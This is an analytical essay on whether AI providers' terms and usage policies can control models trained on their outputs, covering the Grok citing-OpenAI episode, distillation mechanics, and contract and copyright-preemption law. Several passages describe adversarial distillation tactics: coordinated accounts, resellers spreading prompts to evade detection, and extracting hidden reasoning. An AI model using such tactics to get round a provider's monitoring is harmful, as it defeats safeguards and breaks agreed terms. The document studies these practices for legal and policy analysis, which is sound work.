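# Whether an AI provider's usage policies can govern models trained on its outputs

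## Usage policies, distillation and the ways outputs reach other models

Providers of commercial AI assistants, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, publish usage policies that list what customers may and may not do with the assistants. A provider makes its policy binding through its terms of use, the contract a customer accepts in order to use the service. But users copy, post and store the text an assistant produces, and other developers train models on it, with or without the provider's permission. Whether the provider's rules can govern those models is partly a legal question and partly a technical one.

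In December 2023, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, was opening its new chatbot Grok to paying subscribers of the social network X. One subscriber, Jax Winterbourne, tried to get Grok to modify malware. Grok declined because "it goes against OpenAI's use case policy", the Daily Dot reported, and offered advice on protecting a computer system instead. Another user asked how to report a redundant answer and got the email address of OpenAI's support team. OpenAI had neither built nor run Grok, and its usage policy had no legal force over what Grok told xAI's customers.

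On 9 December, xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin posted an explanation, which The Hindu also carried. He wrote that the web "is full of ChatGPT outputs" and that xAI had accidentally picked some up when it trained Grok on a large amount of web data. He called the problem very rare, promised to remove it from later versions and denied that xAI had used any OpenAI code.

Many users did not believe this, and a later admission gave them some support. Reuters' *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print' about OpenAI becoming for-profit* (2026) reported that Musk, who was suing OpenAI over its conversion to a for-profit company, testified in April 2026 that xAI had used OpenAI to train its own models. Musk added that it is "standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI". Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) reported the admission as "to some extent", and The Decoder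 considered the extent still unclear. These reports do not establish what caused the 2023 replies. They give no date for the practice, and checking a model's answers with another model differs from copying the other model's answers into the training data. A user who saw Grok cite OpenAI's policy could not have told whether xAI had sent prompts to ChatGPT or had only collected web pages where other people had pasted ChatGPT's replies.

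### How distillation works

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. A developer trains the model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine those probabilities, to make the tokens in the training text more probable.

In distillation, a developer sends a large set of prompts to a teacher model, stores the answers and trains a student model to predict each answer from its prompt. People need not write all the prompts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique called Self-Instruct, in which the developer gives a strong model a small set of human-written instructions and has it repeatedly generate new tasks with answers. Developers then usually clean the collection by deleting near-duplicates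 and incoherent text, and often have another model score what remains.

The mathematics depends on how much of the teacher the developer can see. Someone who distils a model of their own can read the teacher's full set of probabilities at each position and train the student to match them. Leaving out a few refinements, the quantity to minimise, averaged over the training texts, is

L = Σₜ D(qₜ ‖ pₜ)

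where qₜ is the teacher's probability distribution over the token at position t, pₜ is the student's, and D measures how far apart the two are. A customer of a commercial assistant usually sees only the text. The developer then knows which token the teacher produced at each position, xₜ, but not how probable the alternatives were, and the formula shrinks to

L = −Σₜ log pₜ(xₜ)

This is the ordinary objective for training a model on example answers. If the student gives the teacher's token a probability of 0.1, that position adds about 2.3 to the total (using natural logarithms). After training raises the probability to 0.9, that position adds about 0.1.

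The formula does not depend on whether a sentence is true of the model that learns to produce it. If a stored answer declines a request by citing OpenAI's policy, training makes those words more probable after similar requests, just as it would the steps of a proof. By Babuschkin's account, this happened to Grok, except that the answers were mixed into a mass of web text and xAI had not asked for them. Grok acquired a tendency to produce a certain sentence in a certain context, which it could do without containing the policy or xAI having agreed to it.

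Developers can also have the teacher grade the student's answers, then train the student towards answers that earn better grades. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes accounts that had Claude grade answers against a rubric for this purpose. A student trained on grades alone never has to predict the teacher's sentences, so it will probably pick up less of the teacher's phrasing, including any stock refusals.

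Much distillation is uncontroversial. Providers distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and some let customers do the same. In its issue brief *Adversarial Distillation*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, counts distillation within a company or under a permissive licence as authorised. It reserves the word "adversarial" for covert or indirect extraction, which often breaks the provider's terms.

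### Which safeguards can show up in an answer

A provider protects its service in several places, and only some of these protections show in the text its model produces. Those that do include refusals, caveats, a cautious tone, offers of a safer alternative (as when Grok suggested cybersecurity advice) and any mention of the provider's name or rules. Because all of these are made of tokens, a student model can learn them like any other text.

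Much of the rest of a provider's enforcement happens outside the model. Anthropic lists stricter verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, along with classifiers that scan traffic for suspicious patterns and tools that detect coordinated activity across many accounts. It also withholds commercial access from China. Closing an account produces no text for a student model to train on. A student also learns little from a separate filter that blocks answers before they reach the customer. Its developer might collect the error messages and even work out roughly which topics trigger them, but the filter stays on the provider's servers. The developer would have to build its own filter and pay people to monitor it.

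Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning may include checking the request against the model's rules. According to the Forum, companies typically obscure the full reasoning from users, though distillers work to extract it. A student model trained only on final answers would get any refusals but not the reasoning that led to them.

A safeguard can appear in a model's outputs and still be missing from the ones a developer collects. A developer who wants a model that programs well asks programming questions, which assistants rarely refuse, and can delete the remaining refusals during cleaning. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models "are unlikely to retain those safeguards", and the Forum expects distilled coding models to have learned "little, if any" of their teachers' safety training. Both have a commercial interest in discouraging distillation,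 and neither supports the claim with a measurement. Grok's reply is a small piece of evidence against it, since a fragment of refusal behaviour appeared in another company's model. Experiments can measure how much a student model inherits, and the answer probably depends a good deal on which prompts the developer chose.

### Policy, clause and trained behaviour

Discussions of Grok and later cases often conflate a provider's usage policy, its ban on using outputs for training, and its model's behavior.

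The usage policy governs what customers do with the service and prohibits, for instance, creating malware. A separate contract term, the output-training clause, bars customers from using the answers to train models, or to train models that compete with the provider. According to van Duijn and colleagues, most commercial providers that sell access through an API (an interface by which software sends prompts automatically) include such a clause. A company that asks a million harmless questions about algebra and trains a rival assistant on the answers breaks the clause, even though it never asked for anything dangerous. A customer who asks for malware and trains no model breaks the usage policy instead.

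A provider trains its assistant to decline certain requests, usually with its usage policy in view, but training produces a tendency to refuse, which the provider has to measure. OpenAI's chief executive told US senators in written answers that the company sometimes sets numerical safety targets, such as refusing a certain percentage of outputs in a risk category (Altman, 2023). The usage policy, by contrast, is a contract, and whether a customer has broken it does not depend on whether the model refuses. A customer who obtains malware because the model failed to refuse has still broken the policy, while a customer can be refused an answer to a harmless question without having broken it.

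The Grok episode is less odd than it looked, because a trained behaviour that included the name of a policy had passed from one company's model to another's. The policy remained part of a contract between OpenAI and its customers. Whether xAI had broken an output-training clause was a separate question that depended on how the text had reached xAI's training data.

### Three routes from one model to another

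The most deliberate route is direct querying. A developer, or somebody acting for it, opens accounts with the provider and sends prompts chosen to target the skill its own model lacks. This leaves traces that the provider can look for in its own traffic. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Such a prompt is unremarkable on its own but becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Distillers respond by buying access through resellers, who spread the prompts over many accounts and mix them with unrelated customers' requests. The Forum acknowledges that every method it describes also has benign uses, which makes detection hard. The distillation disputes of 2026, including Anthropic's accusations against the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek,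 Moonshot and MiniMax, mostly concern this route.

Outputs also reach other models through conversations that users publish. People share chats they find useful or funny, and others gather them into datasets. The best known is ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. These datasets are convenient for developers because the prompts and answers are already paired and using them requires no account with the provider, but the developers don't choose the questions. The provider has a contract with the user who posted the chat, but may have none with the developer who downloads it.

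Finally, outputs can end up in another model's training data unintentionally. People paste assistants' answers into forum posts, articles and product pages, often without a label, and web crawlers then collect them for training. xAI gave this explanation, and DeepSeek has given a similar one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on its reasoning model, describes the underlying base model's training data as plain web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data added. But some of those pages contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model may have indirectly acquired knowledge from other models as a result.

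Both companies had a reason to prefer this explanation, since using text scraped from the open web doesn't imply having an OpenAI account or intending to copy. It is still credible, because ChatGPT had been public for a year by late 2023 and a developer who gathers billions of words cannot read them all. A developer could also use several routes in the same year, finding ChatGPT's answers in its web data, downloading a collection of shared chats and querying a third company's model. People also post a student model's answers online, where other developers scrape them. A phrase that one provider trained into its assistant can therefore appear in a model whose developer never dealt with that provider or knowingly used its outputs.

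### Stopping the training and controlling the model

A provider may want to know whether it can stop another developer from training on its outputs, or whether it can control how the trained model behaves or what people use it for. These two questions are easy to confuse.

Success in restricting training on a provider's outputs does not assure success in governing how the trained model behaves, or vice versa. Suppose a provider detects a distillation campaign, closes the accounts and wins damages in court. It has made the training harder and more expensive, but unless it also obtains an order against the model itself, the student model will keep answering as its developer trained it to. Conversely, OpenAI had not kept its text out of xAI's training data, and for a short time Grok refused at least one request in OpenAI's name. This influence gave OpenAI little if any control, since Babuschkin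 promised to remove the behaviour from future versions and OpenAI's usage policy gave it no means of objecting.

A provider that permits the distillation has no need to stop it and can negotiate in advance what the student may do. Even then, a student that behaves like its teacher could be used in ways the provider would not allow. For example, it might keep every one of its teacher's refusals about malware while its operator uses it to sort intercepted messages by political opinion. The teacher's provider may well forbid its own customers to do this, but each request would look like ordinary text classification, so a student that had learned to refuse only openly dangerous requests would have no reason to refuse.

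## Whom a provider's terms of use bind

A provider that wants to stop a developer from training on its outputs turns first to the contract its customers accept. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) surveyed 86 generative AI tools and found that all of them had online terms. But a clause restricting training on outputs helps the provider only if the developer agreed to it and its wording covers what the developer did.

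### What the clauses forbid

Davidson, Muir and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared five providers' terms as they stood in November 2025 and found that they varied substantially in strictness, as do the terms considered here. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) covers individuals, and its *Europe Terms of Use* contains the same training ban. Its *Business Terms* or *Services Agreement* covers companies and software developers. Anthropic likewise has *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for individuals and *Commercial Terms* for businesses.

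xAI, now part of SpaceX, contracts under the name SpaceXSI. Its ban appears in SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which applies to every user, and again in SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for business customers. For Google, Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, quote the clause that applied in February 2025 to developers using its Gemini models.

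| Terms | What the customer may not do | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals | Use output to develop models; extract output automatically | Models that compete with OpenAI |
| OpenAI, businesses | Use output to develop models, or let end users do so | Models that compete with OpenAI's products, unless a "Permitted Exception" applies |
| Anthropic, individuals | Use the service, or help someone else use it, to develop competing products, including by training models | Competing models, or possibly any model |
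| Anthropic, businesses | Use the service to build a competing product or train models | Competing models |
| Google, developers, quoted by Henderson and Lemley | Use the service to develop models | Models that compete with services such as the Gemini API |
| SpaceXSI, all users | Use the service or output to develop machine learning models or competing products, or help anyone do so; distil outputs | Possibly any model |
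| SpaceXSI, businesses | Train on output, or let anyone else do so | Any AI system, unless an order form allows it |

Most of these clauses cover only models that compete with the provider. A hospital might have an assistant label ten thousand old letters by department, then train a small model on the labels to sort new letters. This model doesn't compete with OpenAI in any ordinary sense, so OpenAI's clause probably doesn't apply to it. SpaceXSI's business terms would require the hospital to have permission in its order form. Anthropic's consumer wording is less clear. It bars customers from developing competing products and mentions training "any" AI model as an instance, which a reader could take as an example of competing or as a ban on all training.

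OpenAI's clause restricts what a customer does with output, while Anthropic's and Google's restrict what a customer uses the service for. Someone who saves chats with Claude about cooking, and only later decides to train a rival recipe assistant on them, has arguably never used the service to develop anything. This argument would be much weaker for saved ChatGPT conversations.

Whom a provider's terms bind doesn't depend on whether the provider owns the output. OpenAI assigns to the user whatever rights it has in the output, "if any". SpaceXSI does the same for businesses, and its *Terms of Service* (2026) for consumers leaves ownership with the user. Anthropic assigns its rights only "subject to" the user's compliance with the terms, so a user who trains a rival model might never receive them. Withholding those rights would have little effect if Anthropic never had any.

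Users may generally share the output they own, within limits. OpenAI requires them to follow a separate policy on sharing and publication and forbids them to pass output off as human work. SpaceXSI's consumer terms require permission and a credit when someone uses output, which is odd because the user supposedly owns it. Anthropic's terms recognize that users may share their conversations with others. None of the three consumer contracts requires a person who posts a chat to make its readers accept the training ban.

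The clauses also set no rules for how a model trained on outputs must behave. A developer who breaks a clause has no further duty under it to preserve the teacher's refusals, adopt the provider's usage policy or test the new model for safety. SpaceXSI's business terms come closest, because they require a customer to hold its own end users to terms at least as protective as SpaceXSI's. But that duty concerns people who reach SpaceXSI's service through the customer's product, and a student model running on the developer's own computers is a different service.

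### How a web page becomes a contract

Few people read the terms they accept. Newman and Sawicki cite a study in which 0.2% of a large sample of internet users clicked a link to the terms. US courts still treat online terms as contracts if the website gave reasonable notice of them.

How much notice a user gets depends on the design of the page. According to Henderson and Lemley, the federal appeals court that covers California distinguishes three designs. Courts will enforce terms that users must click to accept (clickwrap), but not terms that a site merely posts somewhere while treating browsing as consent (browsewrap). Many sites instead put a notice beside the sign-in button saying that anyone who continues accepts the terms. Courts enforce some of these "sign-in wraps" and reject others, depending largely on how visible the notice was. When Henderson and Lemley examined the sites, ChatGPT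 used a sign-in wrap, while Claude required people to accept its terms before they could create an account.

A provider cannot use its terms to remove the need for notice. Under SpaceXSI's consumer terms, anyone who interacts with the service has agreed to them, but a court would still ask whether that person had a fair chance to see them. The provider's position is weaker still if people can use the service without an account. In January 2024, a federal court in California rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data, a company that scraped Facebook and Instagram, because Bright Data could reach the public pages without logging in. Later that year, OpenAI offered a version of ChatGPT that required no login.

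A developer running a large distillation campaign will seldom avoid a provider's terms by arguing that it never accepted them. It will usually need accounts to collect hundreds of thousands of answers, and opening an account normally means accepting the terms.

### Agreement, breach and loss

A provider that sues for breach of contract must prove that the defendant agreed to the terms and broke them. To recover more than nominal damages, it must also prove that the breach caused it a loss.

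A provider can easily prove that a developer agreed to its terms when the developer opened an account in its own name. This is harder when the prompts come through resellers or from hundreds of accounts under invented names, as in the campaigns Anthropic has described. An employee or contractor who opens an account on a developer's behalf will generally bind the developer to the terms. The provider still has to connect that person to the developer, and its only evidence may be payment records or shared network addresses.

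To prove breach, a provider must show what happened to its model's answers after they left its servers. It can use its logs of prompts and replies to establish that a customer extracted output automatically, which OpenAI's terms for individuals forbid whether or not the output is used for training. To show that someone trained a model on the output, however, it needs the developer's internal records, a witness or an admission. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) describes Musk's testimony of April 2026 as an admission that xAI violated OpenAI's terms, but news outlets reported only that Musk had admitted to the training. A court would still have to decide which terms xAI had accepted, when it had accepted them, and whether the resulting model competed with OpenAI's.

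Loss may be the hardest part of the claim to prove. Damages for breach of contract normally aim to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. A distiller that had kept its promise would not have sent the prompts, so the provider would have earned less in fees. To claim more than a nominal sum, the provider has to show that it lost customers to the student model, or perhaps show what it would have charged for permission to train. Either calculation can be challenged. For example, customers may have left because the student model was cheaper, or because it was better at programming for reasons unrelated to the copied answers.

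The contract can limit the claim further. SpaceXSI's business terms exclude lost profits for both sides and cap most liability at the fees for the preceding twelve months. The cap does not apply when a customer breaches the acceptable use policy, which bans distilling. The exclusion of lost profits still applies to such a breach, unless the customer acted with gross negligence, fraud or wilful misconduct. SpaceXSI would probably argue that a planned distillation campaign was wilful, but it would have to prove that too.

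Money is also a poor substitute for the order to stop that a provider may want. OpenAI's terms for individuals send most disputes to private arbitration but let either side ask a court to halt unauthorised use or abuse of the service. An order limited to halting such use or abuse would not cover a finished student model, and OpenAI's terms provide no remedy that would.

### Why the restriction stays behind when the text moves

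The analysis so far assumes that the developer dealt with the provider. If the developer got the outputs from someone else, the provider may be unable to enforce its terms because of privity, the rule that a contract binds only those who agreed to it.

Some restrictions follow property from owner to owner. A landowner who promises a neighbour never to build above two storeys can often bind whoever buys the land next, because the law treats certain promises as attached to the land and a buyer can look them up in a public register. Courts have been much less willing to let restrictions follow ordinary goods. In 1908 the US Supreme Court decided a case about a novel whose publisher had printed a notice inside forbidding anyone to sell it for less than a dollar. The department store Macy's sold copies for 89 cents. Macy's had not promised the publisher anything about price, and the Court held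 that copyright gave the publisher no power to control later sales.

A publisher that owns a book's copyright can sue anyone who prints new copies without permission. Henderson and Lemley argue that an AI provider usually has no such right over its model's outputs, because they mostly fall outside copyright and providers generally disclaim ownership of them anyway. They conclude that no property right supports the provider's restriction on how outputs are used. They compare the provider to a dictionary publisher that tries to control how readers use the words they learned from it.

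Property rights matter here because they bind people who never agreed to them. Someone who copies protected software without following its licence, for example, infringes the copyright. But a promise about unprotected text binds only the person who made it. Henderson and Lemley conclude that terms of service don't "run with" an AI's output, so users can post it, and competitors who find it can train on it. A user who contributed enough to an answer might own a copyright in it, but then the user, not the provider, would have the right to sue.

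Henderson and Lemley also think that bans on competing models are bad policy, which may colour their reading of the more contested doctrines. The point about privity does not depend on that view. Even if a provider's terms are fair, the provider has no contract with a stranger who found its model's output on a public page.

A developer that never accepted the provider's terms may still be liable if it worked with a user who did. If a developer pays contractors to open accounts, collect answers and post them on a website that only the developer visits, a court is unlikely to accept that it found the text innocently. The contractors may have been its agents, in which case their agreement binds it. Even without agency, a developer who persuades a customer to break the terms may face a claim for interference with the contract, which is separate from a claim for breach. Either way, the provider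 needs evidence of the arrangement. Merely knowing where the text came from does not make the developer a party to the provider's contract.

### One set of answers, five parties

The following example shows which parties the contracts bind. Suppose a provider's assistant explains chemistry unusually well. A developer wants to build a rival tutoring assistant, and a school-software company, the deployer, wants to run the rival in its app.

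In the simplest version, the developer opens a business account, asks 200,000 chemistry questions and trains on the answers. The developer is then also the user, and no dataset host is involved. The provider has a contract claim against the developer under any of the clauses in the table, but it must prove breach and loss, and copyright and competition law may give the developer a defence. The provider has no contract claim against the deployer, which accepted the developer's terms but not the provider's. If the provider wins an order that forces the developer to withdraw the model, the deployer may have a claim against the developer for failing to supply what it sold. A deployer that already has a copy of the model on its own servers can probably keep using it unless the order or its contract with the developer prevents this.

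Suppose that the developer never queries the service. A schoolteacher asks the provider's assistant about reaction rates and posts the conversation for colleagues. A dataset host combines the chat with 90,000 others and offers the collection for download. The developer downloads it and trains the tutoring assistant on it.

The provider has a contract with the teacher, but the teacher may not have broken it. OpenAI's terms for individuals prohibit using output to develop a competing model, and posting a chat does not do that. Anthropic's ban on helping others covers help in using its service, which the developer never used. SpaceXSI has a better argument because its policy bars users from assisting anyone in developing machine learning models, though a teacher who posted a chat for colleagues would reasonably answer that they assisted nobody. A business customer of SpaceXSI would have a weaker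 defense, because it promises not to permit any third party to train on its output. Even if the provider proved a breach, its loss from one evening's conversation would be close to nothing.

The provider and the dataset host probably have no relevant contract, because the host collected the chats from people who posted them and did not need to use the provider's service to do so. If the host makes people click to accept its own ban on commercial training before they download the chats, it has a contract claim against a developer that ignores the ban. The provider could enforce that claim only if the host's terms gave it that right, and a host that has lost no money has little reason to sue for the provider's benefit.

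The provider has no contract claim against the developer either if the developer never accepted its terms. Even if the developer has an account, the provider might still have no claim. OpenAI defines output as what a user receives in response to their own input, and SpaceXSI's business terms define it by what the customer and its users submit. On the natural reading, a ban on training with "Output" therefore does not cover answers the provider gave to someone else, such as a schoolteacher. A developer would not have promised to keep other people's ChatGPT conversations out of its training data just by having staff who use ChatGPT to draft emails.

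The deployer is even further removed from the provider because its contract is with the developer. That contract may forbid certain uses of the tutoring assistant, but the developer chooses which ones. If the deployer uses the assistant to write exam answers for cheating pupils, the provider has no contract claim under its usage policy against academic dishonesty. The same is true when chatbot text enters training data by accident through a web crawl, as xAI and DeepSeek said had happened to them. In that case, there may also be no dataset host whose terms the developer could have broken.

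### When the provider agrees to the training

In authorised distillation, the provider deals directly with the developer, so it knows who is training on its outputs and has that company's signature. It can also ask for conditions on the student model, which none of the standard clauses contains. An agreement could require the developer to test the student's refusals before release, forbid certain uses, allow inspections, and delete the model after a serious breach. Each would be an ordinary contractual promise. A negotiated contract may also fare better against preemption, since the judge in one scraping case that Henderson and Lemley discuss distinguished terms imposed on millions of users from a bargain between two sophisticated companies.

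The published terms allow for agreements that permit otherwise banned uses, but mostly leave open what those agreements contain. OpenAI's business agreement exempts a "Permitted Exception" from its ban. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, Anthropic's business clause exempts anything Anthropic has expressly approved. SpaceXSI leaves permission to the order form, the document that sets out what a particular customer is buying.

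If a developer's order form granted permission to train and added nothing else, SpaceXSI's standard terms would still require the developer to follow the acceptable use policy and help investigate suspected breaches, including by handing over relevant logs. The policy bans harmful uses of outputs as well as of the service, so SpaceXSI could argue that running a student model trained on those outputs counts as using them. That argument would be strained, because the ban reads as a rule about text. The standard terms don't require the student model to refuse any requests.

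Ownership of the student model would also be uncertain. The customer owns the output "in perpetuity", but SpaceXSI keeps all rights in its models and in "derivatives" of them. A careful developer would use the order form to settle whether a model trained on that output is a derivative of SpaceXSI's model. When the contract ends, the customer must stop using the service, but the terms do not require it to delete the output or any model trained on it. A provider that wants the student deleted when the contract ends has to negotiate for that.

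A negotiated contract can let a provider cut off a customer without proving that the customer broke a rule or caused a loss, as OpenAI's dispute over Cursor, a coding tool built partly on its models, shows. OpenAI writes that it typically relies on custom contracts with large partners to ensure that they comply with its terms. Its agreement with Cursor gave it a limited period to cancel if Cursor changed hands. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI gave notice on 28 August 2026 that it intended to stop supplying models, proposed a shutoff date of 12 November and declined to provide future models. But the contract was for supplying models, not distilling them, and OpenAI could withdraw only access to its own service.

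A provider keeps much more control if it hosts the student model. Every request then passes through its service, where it can apply its usage policy, run filters and close the accounts of customers who break the rules. Once the provider gives the developer a copy of the student, or lets the developer train one elsewhere, it relies on contractual promises again.

Those promises can extend to deployers, but only through the developer. SpaceXSI already does this for products built on its service. The business customer must bind its end users to protective terms and is responsible for what they do, while SpaceXSI has no direct contract with them. A distillation agreement could likewise require the developer to impose the provider's usage rules on every deployer. It could also require each deployer's contract to let the provider enforce those rules directly. Every new recipient of the student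 model would have to sign as well. If one of them posted the model online without terms, people who downloaded it would have made no promise to the provider.

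## How copyright and competition law limit the terms

A developer who accepted a provider's terms and then broke them may still have a defence. US courts sometimes refuse to enforce a contract because it conflicts with federal copyright law or competition law. Both objections are stronger when the provider owns no copyright in the text it wants to control, and it probably owns none in its model's outputs.

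### Who owns a model's answers

US copyright law protects only works with a human author. In its March 2023 guidance, the US Copyright Office said it would not register material that a machine produces without creative input from a person. As Henderson and Lemley recount, the Office compared a prompt to the instructions a client gives a commissioned artist. If someone asks for a poem about copyright law in Shakespeare's style, the model determines the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure. The Office kept this position in its January 2025 report on copyrightability, concluding that prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors.

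The courts have upheld the basic rule that copyright requires a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture that he said his AI system had made on its own. The Copyright Office refused, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* a federal appeals court agreed in March 2025. The Supreme Court has since declined to hear the case (Karim, 2026, *Stealing the mind of a machine*). The case was easy because Thaler named the machine as the sole author, and it leaves open how much a person must add to count as an author. The Office has registered a graphic novel as a compilation while denying protection to the AI-generated images in it. A user who heavily rewrites a chatbot's answer may likewise own the rewriting.

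None of this helps the provider claim copyright in an answer, because it wrote neither the prompt nor the answer. Its engineers chose the training data and methods, but they had even less control over the wording of a particular reply than the user who asked for it. A provider also could not easily sue over rights that it has assigned to the user or, like Google, promised not to claim.

Karim concludes that training on uncopyrightable outputs does not infringe copyright. His further claim that distillation copies behaviour rather than text is less sound, because a developer has to store the teacher model's answers before training on them, and storing text means copying it. The developer is safe mainly because the provider has no copyright in those answers.

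Copyright in the model itself is also doubtful. Training sets the model's weights, often billions of numbers, and no engineer chooses them one by one. Henderson and Lemley compare choosing the training data to writing a prompt, because in both cases a person gives general directions and an automated process produces the result. The Copyright Act also excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation", and weights are arguably just a procedure for turning one string of text into another.

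Courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though programmers rarely write it by hand. A provider could cite that protection to defend copyright in its weights, but software translates object code from a program that a person wrote, and weights have no such original. Copyright in a compilation covers only a creative selection or arrangement. A provider could call its weights a compilation of the training data, but taking nearly everything a web crawler can reach involves little selection. Calling the weights a compilation would also be risky for a company that authors and newspapers are suing, because they allege that its models contain copies of their work.

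Even if copyright clearly protected a model's weights, it would do little to stop distillation, because the student model's developer computes new weights from the teacher model's answers without seeing the teacher's weights. Copyright in weights matters more when people download a model, since open-weight licences usually rely on it.

### When copyright law overrides a contract

Contract law in the United States is mostly state law, and federal law displaces, or preempts, state law that conflicts with it. Federal copyright law can preempt a contract claim in two ways.

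Express preemption comes from section 301 of the Copyright Act. A judge first considers whether the material is of a kind that copyright deals with, such as writing or music. If it is, the judge compares the plaintiff's claim with a copyright owner's exclusive rights, which include copying, adapting and distributing a work. A state-law claim equivalent to one of these rights fails. The claim survives if the plaintiff must prove an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim.

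For example, one contract might forbid a customer to copy a list, while another lets the customer copy it for $100. A customer breaks the first contract just by copying, so a claim under it looks much like a copyright claim. The second contract includes a promise to pay, which courts often accept as an extra element. Proof that the customer acted knowingly usually would not count as one, because it narrows the claim without changing its nature.

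Section 301 of the Copyright Act can apply even when nobody owns a copyright in the material. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that the Act's preemption is "notably broader than the wing of its protection". If it were not broader, a company could use contracts to restrict material that Congress had left free to use.

A provider might answer that text without a human author is not a work of authorship, so section 301 does not apply to it. This argument has some support in a 2004 Eleventh Circuit decision, which allowed a claim over the taking of ideas on the ground that ideas fall outside copyright's subject matter. Henderson and Lemley consider that decision an outlier at odds with the statute, but a provider could still cite it to argue that having no copyright makes its contract safer.

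Under conflict preemption, a judge considers whether enforcing the contract would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve. Congress gave authors limited control over their works and left the rest to the public, including facts, ideas and fair use, which allows some copying of protected works without permission. A contract claim might upset that balance even if it has several elements that a copyright claim lacks, so the test does not depend on comparing the elements of the two claims.

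### Three companies that sued over text they did not own

The leading case for enforcing such contracts is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling a database of listings from over 3,000 telephone directories. It sold the database on CD-ROM, charging businesses more than consumers, and the consumer version came with a licence that forbade commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version and resold the listings online for less than ProCD charged businesses.

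The Seventh Circuit assumed that copyright did not protect the listings and enforced the licence anyway. Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that a copyright restricts everyone, while a contract restricts only the people who agreed to it. ProCD's licence would not bind a stranger who found the disc in the street. On this view, the agreement is the extra element, so copyright law will almost never expressly preempt an ordinary contract.

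This reasoning favors providers, but it depends on privity, the rule that a contract binds only its parties. An output-training clause that bound third parties would look much more like a copyright.

Many courts follow *ProCD*, but the Second Circuit, which covers New York, did not in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius runs a website where music fans transcribe song lyrics. It alleged that Google got its transcriptions from an intermediary that had scraped them, and that Genius lost visitors because Google displayed them in search results. Google said it had paid the companies that owned the lyrics. Genius did not own them, so it sued for breach of its terms of service.

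The court held that the Copyright Act preempted Genius's claim. Genius wanted to control the copying and reuse of text, as a copyright owner does, and its users' agreement to the terms did not make the claim different in kind from a copyright claim. In June 2023 the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. Henderson and Lemley consider the facts almost identical to those of distillation, because in both a company uses its terms to restrict what others do with text in which it has no copyright.

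Both of these decisions concerned express preemption. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge William Alsup of the federal trial court in San Francisco relied on conflict preemption instead. Bright Data, which had defeated Meta's contract claim a few months earlier, scraped public posts from X and sold them. X had only a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts, so it could not sue for copyright infringement. It sued for breach of its terms of use and brought other state-law claims.

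Judge Alsup ruled that copyright law preempted X's claims against Bright Data over the scraping and sale of posts. X was trying to exclude others from users' posts, though the users had not given it that right. Its terms would also have prevented Bright Data from relying on fair use, and they restricted material that Congress had left free to use, such as user names and likes. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Blockbuster Ruling* notes that the judge also recalled the Ninth Circuit's warning, in an earlier scraping case, about "information monopolies" over data that companies do not own.

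A promise to pay tends to save a contract from express preemption, but Judge Alsup held X's wish to be paid for the data against the company because he saw it as an attempt to sell something X did not own. He accepted that state privacy laws could survive preemption, since they serve a purpose outside copyright, but found that X was protecting its data sales and not its users' privacy.

Lawyers disagree about the decision. Law professor Guy Rub welcomed it in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, arguing that contracts should not undercut federal policy. He also noted the practical advantage that the judge could avoid many Ninth Circuit decisions rejecting express preemption of contract claims. A commentary on JD Supra, which publishes law firms' articles, questioned whether restricting uncopyrightable items could be a ground for preemption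 when those items fall outside copyright law. If that criticism is right, it also helps AI providers, whose outputs are mostly uncopyrightable.

### What courts have done since Bright Data

A trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, and the later rulings conflict. In November 2024 Judge Alsup let X amend its complaint, but he again rejected its claims over scraped data and allowed only those over Bright Data's access to the platform (MLex, 2024). An AI provider could try to use the same distinction by suing a distiller for opening hundreds of false accounts or overloading the provider's servers, rather than for what the distiller later did with the answers.

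A second case from the same federal district is better for companies that enforce their terms. Reddit sued Anthropic in California state court for allegedly scraping its users' posts to train Claude. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that copyright law preempted all of Reddit's claims. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* quotes Anthropic's argument that there was "no qualitative difference" between Reddit's claims and copyright claims.

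In March 2026 the federal judge disagreed and sent the case back. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) explains that the judge found extra elements in Reddit's user agreement, which restricted how people could access the site and prohibited conduct that impaired its technical infrastructure. These rules govern how someone obtains text, whereas an output-training clause governs what a customer does with text the provider has already supplied. A provider could therefore rely on this ruling more easily to enforce a ban on automated extraction than a ban on training.

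The ruling also decided only which court should hear the case, and it rested on section 301, not on whether Reddit's terms obstructed federal policy. Anthropic has continued to press its defence. In August 2026 the two companies argued about preemption for nearly two hours before a San Francisco state judge, according to Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026).

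### A training ban and a disinformation ban

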